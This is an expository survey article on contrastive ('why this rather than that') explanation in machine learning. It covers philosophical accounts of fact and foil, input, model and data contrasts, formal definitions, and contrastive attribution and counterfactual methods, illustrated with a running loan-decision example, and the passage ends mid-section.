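# Contrastive explanation in machine learning: other inputs, other models, other data, and explanations without a contrast

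## What is being explained, and what a contrast is

A contrastive explanation answers a question of the form "why this rather than that?". Philosophers of science have argued about such explanations since around 1980, and the topic has since become standard in machine learning research. Suppose a lender's software turns down a loan application. The applicant may ask why she was refused rather than given a loan, and a familiar kind of answer describes a change in her circumstances that would have got her the loan. Other answers keep her circumstances the same and compare the software with other software that would have decided differently, or describe how it would have decided if it had learned from other examples. Some answers seem to involve no comparison at all, such as a plain statement of the rule that the software follows.

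These answers draw on different parts of a machine-learning system, so the parts come first.

### From past cases to a decision

In a traditional program, programmers write the rules that determine every prediction. In machine learning, according to Beisbart and Räz (2022) in *Philosophy of science at sea*, the creators specify only how the algorithm learns to make its predictions. In supervised learning, the dominant kind, the algorithm learns from examples that come with the correct answer, or label, such as photographs with the name of the animal in each.

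*From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz 2024) divides supervised learning into five parts. The first is a system in the world, S, such as a population of loan applicants. The second is a dataset D sampled from S, a list of pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) in which xᵢ is an input and yᵢ its label. The third is an optimisation procedure O, which adjusts the numerical parameters of the fourth, a model M, to minimise its errors on D by some chosen measure. The fifth is the predictor function F that the trained model computes, which assigns an output to every possible input, including those not in D. For an input x, the output is ŷ = F(x), where the hat marks a prediction rather than a true label.

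The model M is easily confused with its predictor function F. F specifies only which output M gives for each input, not how M computes it, so two models that work quite differently inside can share the same F. A model's internal workings can also be hard to understand even when nothing is hidden. Researchers may know every parameter of a deep neural network, a model made of many layers of simple connected units, and still, as Beisbart and Räz point out, be unable to match the activity of the units to features that people recognise in the data.

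Suppose a lender has records of six past applicants, and the only input is yearly income in thousands. The lender refused the applicants with incomes of 20, 30 and 40 and approved those with 52, 60 and 98. These six pairs of income and decision are the dataset, and there is more than one way to turn them into a rule.

Rule A takes the mean income of each group and approves anyone above the midpoint between the two means. The refused applicants have a mean of (20 + 30 + 40)/3 = 30 and the approved ones a mean of (52 + 60 + 98)/3 = 70, which puts the midpoint at 50. The predictor function is then:

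F(x) = approved if x > 50, and refused otherwise.

Rule B finds the past applicant whose income is closest to the new applicant's and copies the decision that person received.

Both rules fit all six cases. The refused incomes lie below 50 and the approved ones above it, and under rule B each past applicant is their own nearest case. This perfect fit is weak evidence for either rule, because all six cases were used for training. Researchers usually hold back part of the data as a test set, to check a trained model on cases it was not trained on. The two rules may still disagree on a seventh applicant. The labels are also the lender's own past decisions and don't show who repaid, so at best either rule reproduces how the lender tends to decide.

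A new applicant has an income of 47. The lender uses rule A, and rule A refuses her. She asks: "Why was I refused?"

### Fact and foil

Räz defines an explanation, as a first approximation, as an answer to a why-question, though people also ask for explanations with "how". The explanandum is what needs explaining, and the explanans is what explains it. If someone asks why the window shattered, the explanandum is the shattering and the explanans is the rock that hit it. The rock is a cause, but Räz also admits structural, statistical and mathematical explanations, which cite no causes. People can therefore disagree about what an explanation of a predictor function is. Buijsman (2026) interprets explainable AI in non-causal terms in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, a chapter in the same volume as Räz's.

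A why-question can mean several things. Shan, in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, gives the example of a copper sample that burns green. Someone who asks why may want to know why it burned green rather than yellow, why it burned green rather than not burning, or why this sample burned rather than another. An answer to one of these questions may not answer the others. The philosopher Peter Lipton calls the outcome that occurred the "fact" and the alternative the "foil" (a little earlier, Bas van Fraassen wrote of a "contrast class" of alternatives). A contrastive explanation answers the question "why the fact rather than the foil?". For the loan applicant, the fact is "refused" and the obvious foil is "approved".

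People seldom state the foil. Besch and Gerstenberg, in *Why Someone Asked ‘Why’*, give the example of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who supposedly said he robbed banks "because that's where the money is". His answer explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but his questioner wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than leaving them alone.

Besch and Gerstenberg also tested how listeners infer the foil when a question leaves it unstated. In one of their stories Sally opens a window and someone asks why. The question might mean why Sally and not Frank, why she opened it at all, or why she did not turn on the air conditioning instead. About fifty people read fifteen such stories and picked the foil they thought the asker had in mind. Three other groups of about the same size read the same stories and judged what could happen next, which alternative was closest to what did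 happen, or what could have happened instead. Judgements of what could have happened instead correlated most strongly with the choice of foil, at 0.82, against 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what could happen next. The fifteen stories are variations on only five scenarios, and the three kinds of judgement correlate strongly with one another, so the ranking is less certain than it looks from these figures. But it fits the everyday sense that people ask "why?" when they expected something else, and that the listener has to work out what they expected.

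The foil can be unclear even for a loan decision with only two outputs, "approved" and "refused". A refused applicant could be comparing herself with a colleague who got a loan, in which case the foil concerns another person. Even if she does mean "rather than approved", most of her question is still open.

### What may change on the way to the foil

Besch and Gerstenberg give the full form of a contrastive explanation as "E rather than E′ because of C rather than C′". The first contrast is between two outcomes, the fact E and the foil E′. The second is between C, which is whatever the explanation cites, and C′, which is what might have been in its place. For the applicant, E is the refusal and E′ is an approval. C and C′ could be her income and a different income, rule A and another rule, or the six past cases and some other set of cases.

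So a higher income and rule B are things that might lead to the foil of her question, not the foil itself. The two are easy to confuse because people use the word "contrast" for both. When Räz writes of contrasts with respect to inputs, models and data, he means the things that may change.

He proposes that the input should not be the only one of them. He starts with the broadest question, why a person got a certain prediction, which in principle covers the entire history that led to it. One can narrow this to why she got 0 rather than 1 from the same predictor F, and then to which inputs close to hers, by some measure of distance, F would assign 1. F's behavior far from her own case is irrelevant to this last question. Machine-learning researchers usually call an answer to it a counterfactual explanation. It is an input contrast, meaning that the model stays fixed and the input varies.

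Räz grants that the narrow question asks for explanatory information, but he objects that it takes F for granted when F itself may deserve a second look. One might ask whether the lender should be using a different rule, instead of how the applicant should change to suit the current one. Räz would therefore also let the applicant ask which predictor or model produced the decision, and why the lender used it rather than another that might have given a different prediction. He cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that in some settings opaque models predict no better than models people can read. Where that holds, Räz thinks, it may be reason enough to challenge a decision based on an opaque model. He sees no limit in principle to such questions, which can also be about the optimisation, the data, and the fact that anyone is making such decisions at all.

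This is a good argument that an input contrast can miss what a person needs to know, but it is better developed for models than for data. Räz lists data among the things worth varying, but he doesn't work through a case in which different training data would explain an output. His follow-up question also changes what is being explained. "Why did the lender use rule A rather than another rule?" is about the lender's choice, and a good answer gives the lender's reasons. "Why was she refused rather than approved?" is about the refusal, and "because the lender used rule A rather than another rule" is one possible answer. Another rule belongs to the foil only when the fact being explained is the lender's choice. Both questions are worth asking, but an answer to one may not answer the other.

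Computer scientists make a similar division. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that three lines of research that developed separately use much the same techniques. One scores how much each input feature contributes to an output, another does this for each training example, and a third for each internal component of the model. Many of the methods remove or disturb one item and record how the output changes. For example, they cover part of an image with a grey square, retrain the model without one example, or interfere with a few units in a network. This supports Räz's view that the input is one of several places where a comparison can start.

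The two schemes match only in part. Zhang and colleagues mean components of one model, such as a neuron or a layer, whereas Räz wants to compare whole predictors. A score also does not need a foil. A method can report that the grey square lowered the probability of "cat" without anyone specifying what the image should have been classified as instead.

### Four questions in one

With the parts and the terms in place, the applicant's short question turns out to have at least four readings.

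| What "Why was I refused?" may be asking | What may change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| What was it about my income that led to a refusal rather than an approval? | Her income | Rule A, with its threshold of 50 |
| What was it about the choice of rule that led to a refusal rather than an approval? | The rule | Her income and the six past cases |
| What was it about the past cases that led to a refusal rather than an approval? | The past cases | Her income and the recipe behind rule A |
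| What is the rule? | Nothing | Everything |

An answer about her income would be an input contrast, an answer about the choice of rule would be a model contrast, and an answer about the past cases would be a data contrast. All three have the same fact and foil, so naming the foil does little to settle which answer she wants. If she is asking for the rule itself, she has named no foil, but Räz would still count that as a request for explanation.

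"Rule A" names both a recipe and its result, which matters for the reading about past cases. The recipe is to take the midpoint between two group means. It yields 50 for these six applicants, but could yield another number for other applicants. A data contrast applies the same recipe to other cases, while a model contrast applies another recipe to the same cases, so both end with a different predictor function.

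People who stand in different relations to a model ask different things about it. Beisbart and Räz report a proposal on which its creator typically asks how it turns inputs into outputs, while the person it affects is more likely to ask why. But this does not justify assigning the readings by profession, with incomes for applicants and training recipes for engineers. Räz calls it a misconception that an applicant has no use for information about models and training. Her explanandum may be only her own refusal, but the best explanans may still draw on the model and how it was trained.

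She may also want a justification, which none of the four readings captures. Beisbart and Räz suggest that the right to an explanation in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation arguably aims at justification, meaning the reasons that would make a decision acceptable. If the lender tells her that rule A's cutoff is 50, she learns something about why she was refused, but she gets no reason to think that 50 is a sensible cutoff. Beisbart and Räz add that nobody can justify a decision without explaining it to some extent.

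The lender could give her a true answer about her income, the rule or the past cases, and each might give her a different idea of what to do next. We therefore have to ask first whether an explanation needs a contrast, and then which of these it should use. Besch and Gerstenberg assume that explanations are inherently contrastive, Räz denies that all of them are, and the philosophers in Shan's survey have defended both positions and a compromise between them.

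## How a named alternative decides which causes count

Any event has far more causes than anyone would cite in explaining it, and a foil narrows them down. Van Fraassen's example in *The Scientific Image* (1980) is "Why did Adam eat the apple?". As Gijsbers (2011) sets out in *Explanation and determination*, someone who asks this may want to know why Adam ate the apple rather than throwing it away, why he ate the apple rather than another fruit, or why Adam, rather than Satan, ate it. "Because he was hungry" is a good answer to the first question, but it doesn't explain the choice of fruit, since a hungry man might just as well have eaten a pear. Hunger was a cause of Adam's eating the apple whichever question is meant, but it belongs in the answer only if it favours the fact over the foil.

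A foil can make a question easier to answer. Lipton's preference for contemporary plays explains why he once went to see the play *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why he went out at all. According to Gijsbers, this is because someone answering "Why *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*?" may take it as given that Lipton went to one of the two. The answer therefore leaves out everything that got him to the theatre, such as a free evening.

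A foil can also rule out an answer that sounds acceptable without one. Lipton can't explain choosing one play over the other by saying that he was in the mood for a philosophical play, because both are philosophical. Similarly, saying that Kate wrote a good essay doesn't explain why she won an essay prize rather than Frank, because he may have written a good one too, so the explanation has to be that hers was better.

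### Van Fraassen's theory and its gap

Van Fraassen turned these observations into a theory of why-questions. A question has a topic, which is the fact to be explained, and a contrast class, which contains the topic and its alternatives. It also has a relevance relation, which fixes what sort of thing counts as an answer. For Adam, the topic is that he ate the apple, and the contrast class might contain his eating the apple, his eating the pear and his eating the fig. The relevance relation might be that of a motive to an action, or of a bodily process to its result. In Miller's (2021) summary of the theory in *Contrastive explanation*, the asker presupposes that the topic is true and that the other members of the class are false. An answer must be true and stand in the relevance relation to the topic.

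Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon found a gap in this theory in *Van Fraassen on Explanation* (1987). Van Fraassen lets the context of the question determine the relevance relation and doesn't restrict what that relation can be. Some relation can be defined between any two truths, so one truth explains the other whenever the asker has that relation in mind. In their example, someone asks why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on some other date, with astral influence as the relevance relation. A true description of the positions of the stars and planets then counts as an explanation of his death on that date. A more carefully chosen contrast class would not prevent this, because the problem is the lack of restrictions on the relevance relation.

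The natural reply is to admit only relations of dependence that hold in the world, whatever the asker happens to be interested in. Context may then choose among such relations but can't create one. Germund Hesslow's account from 1983, which Miller reports, shows how this might work for causes. Suppose one barn burned down and other barns did not. Someone dropped a lit cigarette in the hay, and the barn also contained oxygen. Hesslow's account has two tests:

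- If the cause had been present in the other cases, the same thing would have happened there.
- If the cause had been absent in this case, it would not have happened here.

The cigarette meets both conditions. Oxygen fails the first because the barns that did not burn also contained it. The planets fail the second because Kennedy would presumably have been shot however they were arranged.

This answers Kitcher and Salmon, but it means that a theory of explanation needs an independent account of what depends on what, as well as a list of alternatives. If that account covers only causes, it excludes the mathematical explanations that Räz wants to admit.

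### Lipton's Difference Condition

In 1990, Lipton proposed using the foil to choose among causes. Under his Difference Condition, an explanation of why P happened rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no corresponding event in the history of not-Q (the events that led to Q not happening).

A stock example concerns paresis, a late complication of untreated syphilis. Smith had untreated syphilis and got paresis, while Jones never had syphilis and did not get paresis. Smith's infection is a cause of his paresis, and it explains why Smith rather than Jones got paresis because Jones had no such infection. If Jones had untreated syphilis too, Smith's infection would still be a cause of his paresis, but it would no longer explain why Smith rather than Jones got paresis, because Jones would have a corresponding infection.

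David Lewis had proposed a similar test in 1986, but his compares the actual history with an imagined one. He says we should cite an event in the history of P that would not have been in the history of Q, if Q had happened. His example was his own visit to Melbourne in 1979. He went there rather than to Oxford because Monash University invited him, and that invitation would presumably have played no part in a trip to Oxford. If Oxford had invited him too, the Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test, but it would no longer explain why he chose Melbourne. It would fail Lipton's test, because the Oxford invitation corresponds to it.

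Whether a cause counts depends on what "corresponding" means. Roughly, a corresponding event is one that would stand to the foil as the cause stands to the fact, but this leaves open how alike the two must be. Suppose Oxford had sent no invitation, but an old friend there had said that Lewis was always welcome. Nothing from Oxford corresponds to the Monash letter if we describe the letter as a formal invitation, but the friend's remark does if we describe it as a sign that people would be glad to see him. The histories are the same under both descriptions. A person can usually tell which description matters, but a program that has to find the difference by itself needs a rule.

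### Miller's definition for AI

Some AI systems accepted questions with foils long before anyone wrote such a rule. MYCIN, an early medical expert system, let users ask "Why didn't you do X?". AI researchers learned of the philosophical theory largely through a survey by computer scientist Tim Miller, who reviewed more than 250 papers from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to one another. In Miller's view, perhaps the most important finding was that explanations are contrastive, meaning that people ask why P happened rather than Q, even if they don't mention Q.

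He gives two reasons why this matters. The foil reveals what the asker expected, and so what they have failed to understand. It also shortens the answer. If a program labels a picture as a crow and someone asks why it didn't choose "magpie", the answer need not mention the beak and feathers, because magpies have them too. It should be about the magpie's white colouring and larger wingspan.

These are good reasons to let users name a foil. The stronger claim, that every explanation has a foil, is still disputed, and the size of the survey can't settle it. The papers are also about people explaining things to people, so they are indirect evidence about what people want from software.

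Miller complains that most AI systems that take "why not" questions make no explicit use of the difference between fact and foil. Some simply give two complete explanations, one for each. His own definition is meant to isolate the difference. He illustrates it with an imaginary program that classifies arthropods by five features and returns "unknown" for any combination outside this table:

| Type | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
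|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

The definition starts from a structural causal model, which is a set of variables and equations that determine the values of some variables from the values of others. Here the five features determine the output. They cause the classification, but the animal is a bee because of its genes.

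Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl had already defined an "actual cause" in such models. Leaving out some refinements, it is a minimal set of actual values such that the outcome would not have occurred if those values had been different. When the program returns "bee", each of the five features is an actual cause, because changing any one of them would change the output, so an explanation without a foil has five causes to cite.

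Now someone asks why the program returned "bee" rather than "fly". Miller's contrastive cause is a pair of settings of the same variables, one actual and one hypothetical. The pair has to meet five conditions:

1. The actual setting is at least part of a cause of the fact.
2. The foil did not occur.
3. In some hypothetical situation that the model allows, the other setting would be at least part of a cause of the foil.
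4. Every variable in the pair has a different value in the two settings.
5. No further variable could be added without breaking one of the other conditions.

The fourth is Lipton's Difference Condition. It excludes legs, eyes and compound eyes because bees and flies do not differ in them. Two pairs remain, a stinger rather than no stinger and four wings rather than two. The program would return "fly" only if both features changed. A bee with four wings but no stinger matches no row of the table, so the program would return "unknown".

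Miller has also defined "corresponding" precisely as the same variable with a different value. This rule is workable, but it leaves the difficult part to whoever chooses the variables.

A contrastive cause becomes a contrastive explanation only if it tells the asker something new. Miller represents the asker's knowledge as the set of situations they still consider possible, and the explanation must be true in some of these and false in others. For example, a program returns "unknown" for a picture of a spider that has lost a leg. The asker can see the spider's eyes but hasn't counted its legs. If they ask why the program returned "unknown" rather than "spider", the explanation is that the spider has seven legs rather than eight.

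Miller calls these questions counterfactual, because the foil is something that might have happened in the same situation but did not. He distinguishes them from "bi-factual" questions, which compare two situations that both occurred, such as why the program returned "bee" for this picture but "fly" for that one. The conditions are much the same, except that the second picture replaces the hypothetical situation. People do ask such questions. In a study Miller cites, some clinicians who used an AI diagnosis system in intensive care wanted to see past patients with similar symptoms but not necessarily the same diagnosis. The two situations can also involve two versions of a model, say before and after an update with new data, and the answer may cite a change in the model's equations as well as in the input.

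Whether a bi-factual question has a foil in the same sense is debatable. Gijsbers would say that the question about Smith and Jones is really two questions, why Smith got paresis rather than staying free of it and why Jones stayed free of it rather than getting it. Each has its own foil, and we answer both by applying the same generalisation about syphilis twice. We can't tell which kind of question we have from the words "rather than". "Why did Kate win first prize rather than Frank?" also names two people, but only one of them could win, so a single comparison of their essays answers it. This seems right, and it matters for the loan applicant whose colleague got a loan. She is asking about a single decision if the lender had money for only one of them, and about two decisions otherwise.

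*Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (McAreavey and Liu, 2023) traces a technical fault in Miller's definition to its source. In its example, a forest fire can be started by lightning alone, or by a dropped match if there is benzine on the ground. The asker knows that lightning struck and that if anyone dropped a match, there was benzine, and wants to know why there was a fire rather than no fire. Miller's definition yields four explanations, none of which includes the lightning. One of them is that nobody dropped a match rather than somebody dropping one, as though the lack of a match had helped to start the fire.

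The trouble comes from Halpern and Pearl's original definition of an explanation, which Halpern has since revised. Under the original definition, "lightning struck and nobody dropped a match" explains the fire, but "lightning struck" does not. McAreavey and Liu rebuild Miller's definition on two newer accounts, Halpern's revision and one by the philosopher Borner. Both versions improve on Miller's by giving the sensible answer that lightning struck rather than not. But both also allow the fire to explain itself ("there was a fire rather than no fire"), though the version based on Halpern's revision classes this answer as trivial.

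They also show, more generally, that all three versions are built the same way, provided that fact and foil exclude each other. Each version takes part of an explanation of the fact and part of what would have explained the foil, and keeps the variables on which the two differ. Any definition of non-contrastive explanation can be used in this procedure, but the contrastive version will have the same faults as that definition. Kitcher and Salmon's objection likewise implied that a foil can select among candidates only once something else has determined what counts as a candidate.

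### Separating what two cases share from what differs

More recent definitions use logic instead of causal models. In these, an explanation identifies the known facts that a conclusion follows from, and it lists what the two cases have in common separately from their differences.

In *Why this and not that?*, Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025) represent the answer as three formulas: one for what is special to the fact, one for what is special to the foil, and one for what they share. The fact's formula and the shared one must together guarantee the fact, and likewise for the foil. Among such triples, the definition picks those with the smallest total length and, if several tie, the ones with the longest shared part. An explanation of why one animal is a cat and another a dog would therefore never list "cannot fly" as a difference, but it might need "cannot fly" in the shared part to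 tell both animals from a crow.

"Why?" and "what is the difference?" can have different answers. Suppose a program classifies a bird as a pelican if it has a pouch under its beak, and as a seagull if it has no pouch, is small, and has either a grey wing or a white body with webbed feet. It is given a large bird with a pouch, a white body, webbed feet and no grey wing. The smallest change that would make this bird a seagull is to remove the pouch and make the bird small. But the shortest reasons for each classification are that this bird has a pouch, whereas a seagull would have no pouch, be small and have a grey wing. The grey wing appears only because "grey wing" is shorter than "white body and webbed feet". This bird wouldn't need a grey wing to become a seagull, because it already has a white body and webbed feet.

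Geibinger and colleagues also ran their definitions on decision trees trained on three small public datasets. One tree classified an iris as versicolor rather than virginica. The shared part was a petal length between 2.45 and 4.75 cm, and the difference was a petal width of at most 1.65 cm. In their commentary, they name length as the thing to change, but by their own formulas a longer petal alone would leave this flower a versicolor. Each tree used at most seven yes-or-no features. The method may be impractical for larger models, because finding the shortest answer is believed to be harder in general than solving NP-complete problems.

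Two other papers apply the idea to knowledge bases, which are collections of facts and general rules. In *Can You Tell the Difference?*, Koopmann, Mahmood and colleagues (2025) explain why one individual belongs to a category and another does not. In their example, an employer interviews anyone who is qualified and has published in a journal. A person is qualified if they lead a research group or have funding. Alice gets an interview and Bob does not. Separate explanations of the two outcomes can easily cite different ways of qualifying. For example, Alice got an interview because she leads a group and has a journal article, while Bob would have got one if he had funding and his conference paper had been in a journal. A contrastive explanation compares them on the same conditions. Both have published, but only Alice has funding and only her paper appeared in a journal.

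Sometimes the foil would contradict the recorded facts. If leading a group were the only way to be qualified, Bob would need to lead one, but he is a postdoc and the rules bar postdocs from leading groups. Koopmann and colleagues therefore add to their definition a list of the recorded facts that would have to be removed, here that Bob is a postdoc.

In *Rethinking Explanations*, Mahmood, Sharma and colleagues (2026) try to apply Lipton's condition about a "corresponding" event literally. In their example, a company hires qualified AI experts. Alice is qualified and publishes on machine learning, which makes her an AI expert. Bob is qualified but publishes on mathematics. The literal method lists the reasons for Alice's success and the facts missing in Bob's case, then crosses out whatever appears in both lists. Nothing ever appears in both, because the reasons are all in the knowledge base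 and the missing facts by definition are not. "Alice is qualified" therefore stays in the explanation, although Bob is qualified too.

They solve this by replacing Alice's name with Bob's. "Alice is qualified" becomes "Bob is qualified", which is true and among the facts that would support hiring him, so Alice's qualification is dropped from the explanation. "Alice publishes on machine learning" becomes "Bob publishes on machine learning", which is not on record, so her publishing stays in. Bob could also have become an AI expert by working on machine learning without publishing, but Mahmood and colleagues prefer the explanation in which his missing reasons most closely resemble Alice's reasons.

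Swapping names works only if the knowledge base describes both people in the same terms. In another example from Koopmann and colleagues, Alice is recorded as a professor and a nominee for a job, and Bob only as qualified. Professors count as qualified, and any qualified nominee gets an offer. An explanation that uses only the recorded facts lists two differences, that Alice is a professor and that she is a nominee. Swapping names does not remove the first, because "Bob is a professor" is not on record, so Bob would wrongly conclude that he needed a professorship. If the program first infers that Alice is also qualified, the only difference left is the nomination.

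## Contrasts with other inputs and other outputs

A program can compare two cases in a knowledge base fact by fact, but in a neural network it has only numbers to compare. The simplest contrastive methods for networks therefore use the scores that a network computes for its possible outputs. They keep the input fixed, let the user choose the foil, and compute the difference between the foil's score and the score of the actual output.

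### Subtracting the foil's score

A classifier typically computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest one. Suppose a photograph shows an animal with fur and whiskers, and these features contribute to two of the scores as follows:

| Feature | Adds to "cat" | Adds to "dog" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Whiskers | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Total | 5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

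The classifier returns "cat". An attribution method divides a score among the features of the input. If we apply it to the "cat" score alone, fur gets 3 and whiskers get 2. But fur is no reason to answer "cat" rather than "dog", because it supports both equally. If we instead apply the method to the "cat" score minus the "dog" score, fur gets 0 and whiskers get the whole difference of 1.5.

A method can make this comparison even if no one names a foil. Networks usually convert their scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If "cat" and "dog" are the only classes, the probability of "cat" depends only on the difference between the two scores, and is about 82% if "cat" scores 1.5 higher. Hiding the fur would lower both scores by 3, so the probability would not change. If "goldfish" were a third class, fur would matter again, because it favours "cat" over "goldfish". So an attribution of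 a probability compares the output with all the others at once, unlike an attribution of a raw score, which involves no other outputs.

Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, brought the subtraction to neural text classifiers. The early layers of such a classifier turn a text into a list of numbers, h. The last layer multiplies h by a list of weights for each class, so that:

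score(fact) − score(foil) = (w_fact − w_foil) · h

The bracket is a single direction in the space of possible h. Any part of h at right angles to it adds the same amount to both scores, so Jacovi and colleagues discard that part. To find out which parts of the text matter, they hide a word, or remove the information about a concept from h, and measure how far the fact's share of the two probabilities falls. In the example above, hiding the whiskers would lower that share from 0.82 to 0.50, and hiding the fur would not lower it.

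One of their classifiers reads short biographies and picks one of 27 professions. They removed the information about gender from h and measured the effect on the choice between each pair of professions. The effect was by far the largest for "paralegal" rather than "attorney", at 0.80, followed by "professor" rather than "teacher", at 0.23. Only 9% of the paralegals in the dataset are men, compared with 62% of the attorneys. An explanation without a foil might have shown that gender affects the output "paralegal", but not that it matters mainly for distinguishing paralegals from attorneys. The technique removes only information that a linear rule can read off h, so earlier layers may still have used gender where the effect was small.

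The foil made a similar difference in a second task, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Models often use shared words as a shortcut to the answer "follows". Jacovi and colleagues found that this shortcut had an effect of 0.43 when the foil was "neither" and only 0.01 when it was "contradicts".

Language models choose among tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) at every step, so a plain attribution mixes together even more possible contrasts. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) gives the example of GPT-2, an early language model, which continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Plain methods often give the most weight to the word just before the prediction, here "from". That word explains why the next one ends in "-ing", but not why it is "barking" rather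 than "crying" or "walking". With "crying" as the foil, the explanation highlights "dog", and with "walking" as the foil, it highlights "stop".

Yin and Neubig adapted three attribution methods. The easiest to follow erases one word at a time:

contrastive score of a word = (fall in the target's score without it) − (fall in the foil's score without it)

For whiskers this gives 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, as before. The other two methods use gradients to estimate how sensitive the difference is to each word, so they don't have to rerun the model for every word.

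They tested the methods on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and the ungrammatical "Many teenagers were helping herself". English grammar makes "teenagers" the decisive word. Across twelve such patterns and two models, the contrastive methods generally ranked the decisive word higher than the non-contrastive versions did, and the non-contrastive versions did not always beat random scores. The advantage tended to grow with the distance between the decisive word and the predicted one.

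This test assumes that a model picks the right word for the reason a grammarian would give. If the model relied on some other cue, a correct attribution would score poorly. The two words in a pair also differ in little besides the feature under test, so subtracting the foil removes most other influences by design. The results are good evidence that plain attributions can hide the relevant word, but weaker evidence that contrastive attributions find what the model relies on when nobody knows the answer beforehand.

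*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the subtraction to mistakes that small language models make on standard benchmarks. The fact is a wrong token, and the foil is a token that would have corrected the answer. In one case, a user asks for a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without commas. Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, writes "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma, where "and" would have complied with the instruction. In the attribution, the word "commas" in the instruction does not count against the comma, though it clearly does in a larger model of the same family.

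Tan and colleagues had difficulty finding foils, because they needed both the first token at which an answer went wrong and a replacement that would correct it. They found a clean pair in only about 200 of 926 failures. In their own judgement, the weights on the input words were enough to explain most of the usable failures in instruction following, agent tasks and coding. Many of the mathematics failures remained unexplained, even after they traced the difference through the model's layers. For example, the 0.6-billion-parameter model calculated that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.4, but then wrote 0 instead of 1 as the next digit, an arithmetic slip that weights on the prompt's words can't explain.

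The same subtraction can measure the effect of a model's internal components. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) takes prompts such as "Virginia State Route 33 is located in" and subtracts the model's score for "Milan" from its score for "Virginia". The researchers corrupt the model's internal activity, restore one component at a time, and check how much of the difference returns.

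### From scores to a different input

The loan applicant can learn from a list of weights that her income counted against her, but not what income would have been enough. The list can also mislead her when features matter only in combination. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) shows this with an example adapted from Miller's arthropods. Someone believes a creature is a bee because it has six legs and four wings. If they hear that it has three wings, they will assume it lost one, but if they hear that it has two, they may decide it is a fly. They will accept that it is a spider only if it has both eight legs and no wings. A single weight for "wings" cannot express any of this, but it is easy to express by describing another creature.

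A counterfactual explanation describes such an alternative input. The same three researchers had introduced the idea to explainable AI in 2017, as an optimisation problem. In the notation of this loan example, the formula that State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) give in *REASONX* is:

min over x′, max over λ:  λ(F(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the actual input, x′ the alternative, and y′ the desired output. The first term penalises outputs that differ from y′, and the second measures the distance between x and x′. This distance is usually weighted, for instance by dividing each feature's change by how much that feature typically varies. λ sets the weight of the penalty, so raising it gives reaching the desired output priority over keeping the distance small.

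Suppose the applicant has an income of 47 under rule A, with 0 for "refused" and 1 for "approved". Keeping her income at 47 gives a loss of λ, because the output misses by 1 and the distance is 0. An income of 51 gives a loss of 4, because the output is right and the distance is 4. If λ is 2, the search keeps her income at 47, and if λ is 100, it changes it. Rule A approves only incomes above 50, so there is no nearest income that gets her the loan. An income of 50.1 works, but 50.01 is nearer, and so on. The sensible answer is that she would have been approved with any income above 50.

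Most methods search by gradient descent, changing the input in small steps in whichever direction reduces the total loss. This requires an output that changes gradually, such as a probability. Gradient descent doesn't work on Rule A because the output is "refused" at both 47 and 48, so the method can't tell which direction to move. For rules with sharp steps, other methods translate the problem into constraints and use a constraint solver.

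### What must be present and what must be absent

Some explanations combine a change that would alter the output with features that are enough to keep it. Dhurandhar and colleagues proposed this in 2018, calling them the pertinent negative and the pertinent positive. The pertinent negative is something absent from the input that would change the output if it were added. The pertinent positive is a small set of features that still produces the same output when everything else is switched off.

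*Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (Artelt and Hammer, 2020) illustrates pertinent positives and pertinent negatives with a refused loan. The applicant repaid her last loan late, has a second credit card and earns less than some threshold. The late repayment and the second card are the pertinent positive, and the lack of a higher income is the pertinent negative.

They also show that a pertinent negative is a counterfactual explanation. To find one, we look for the smallest change δ such that the classifier gives x + δ a different output from x. This is the same as searching for the nearest input x′ = x + δ with that output. Their formula measures δ by adding up the changes in all features, and it lets features decrease as well as increase. A pertinent negative may therefore remove something from the input and, despite its name, need not identify anything absent.

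A pertinent positive takes more work to compute. Artelt and Hammer first switch off as many features as they can without changing the output, usually by setting them to zero. This can also shrink the remaining features far below their original values, so a second step moves those features as close to their original values as possible without changing the output.

The pertinent positive depends on what counts as "off". If "off" means an income of zero, rule A still refuses the applicant, so the program can switch off the applicant's only feature without changing the output, and the pertinent positive is empty. Using the average of the six past incomes as the "off" value gives the same result, because that average is exactly 50, which rule A also refuses. Artelt and Hammer suggest giving only the pertinent negative in such cases, or fixing some features at their real values.

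Unlike a sufficient reason, a pertinent positive does not guarantee the output whatever values the other features take. In the loan example, the late repayment and the second card guarantee refusal only when income is treated as absent, because a high enough income would outweigh them.

### Several nearest inputs

When income is the only feature, we can look for an approval in only one direction. Suppose the lender also considers debt and approves anyone whose income minus debt is more than 40. The applicant earns 47 and owes 10, which leaves 37. To be approved, she could earn a little over 3 more, owe a little over 3 less, or combine the two. If distance is the sum of the changes, all these alternatives are equally near.

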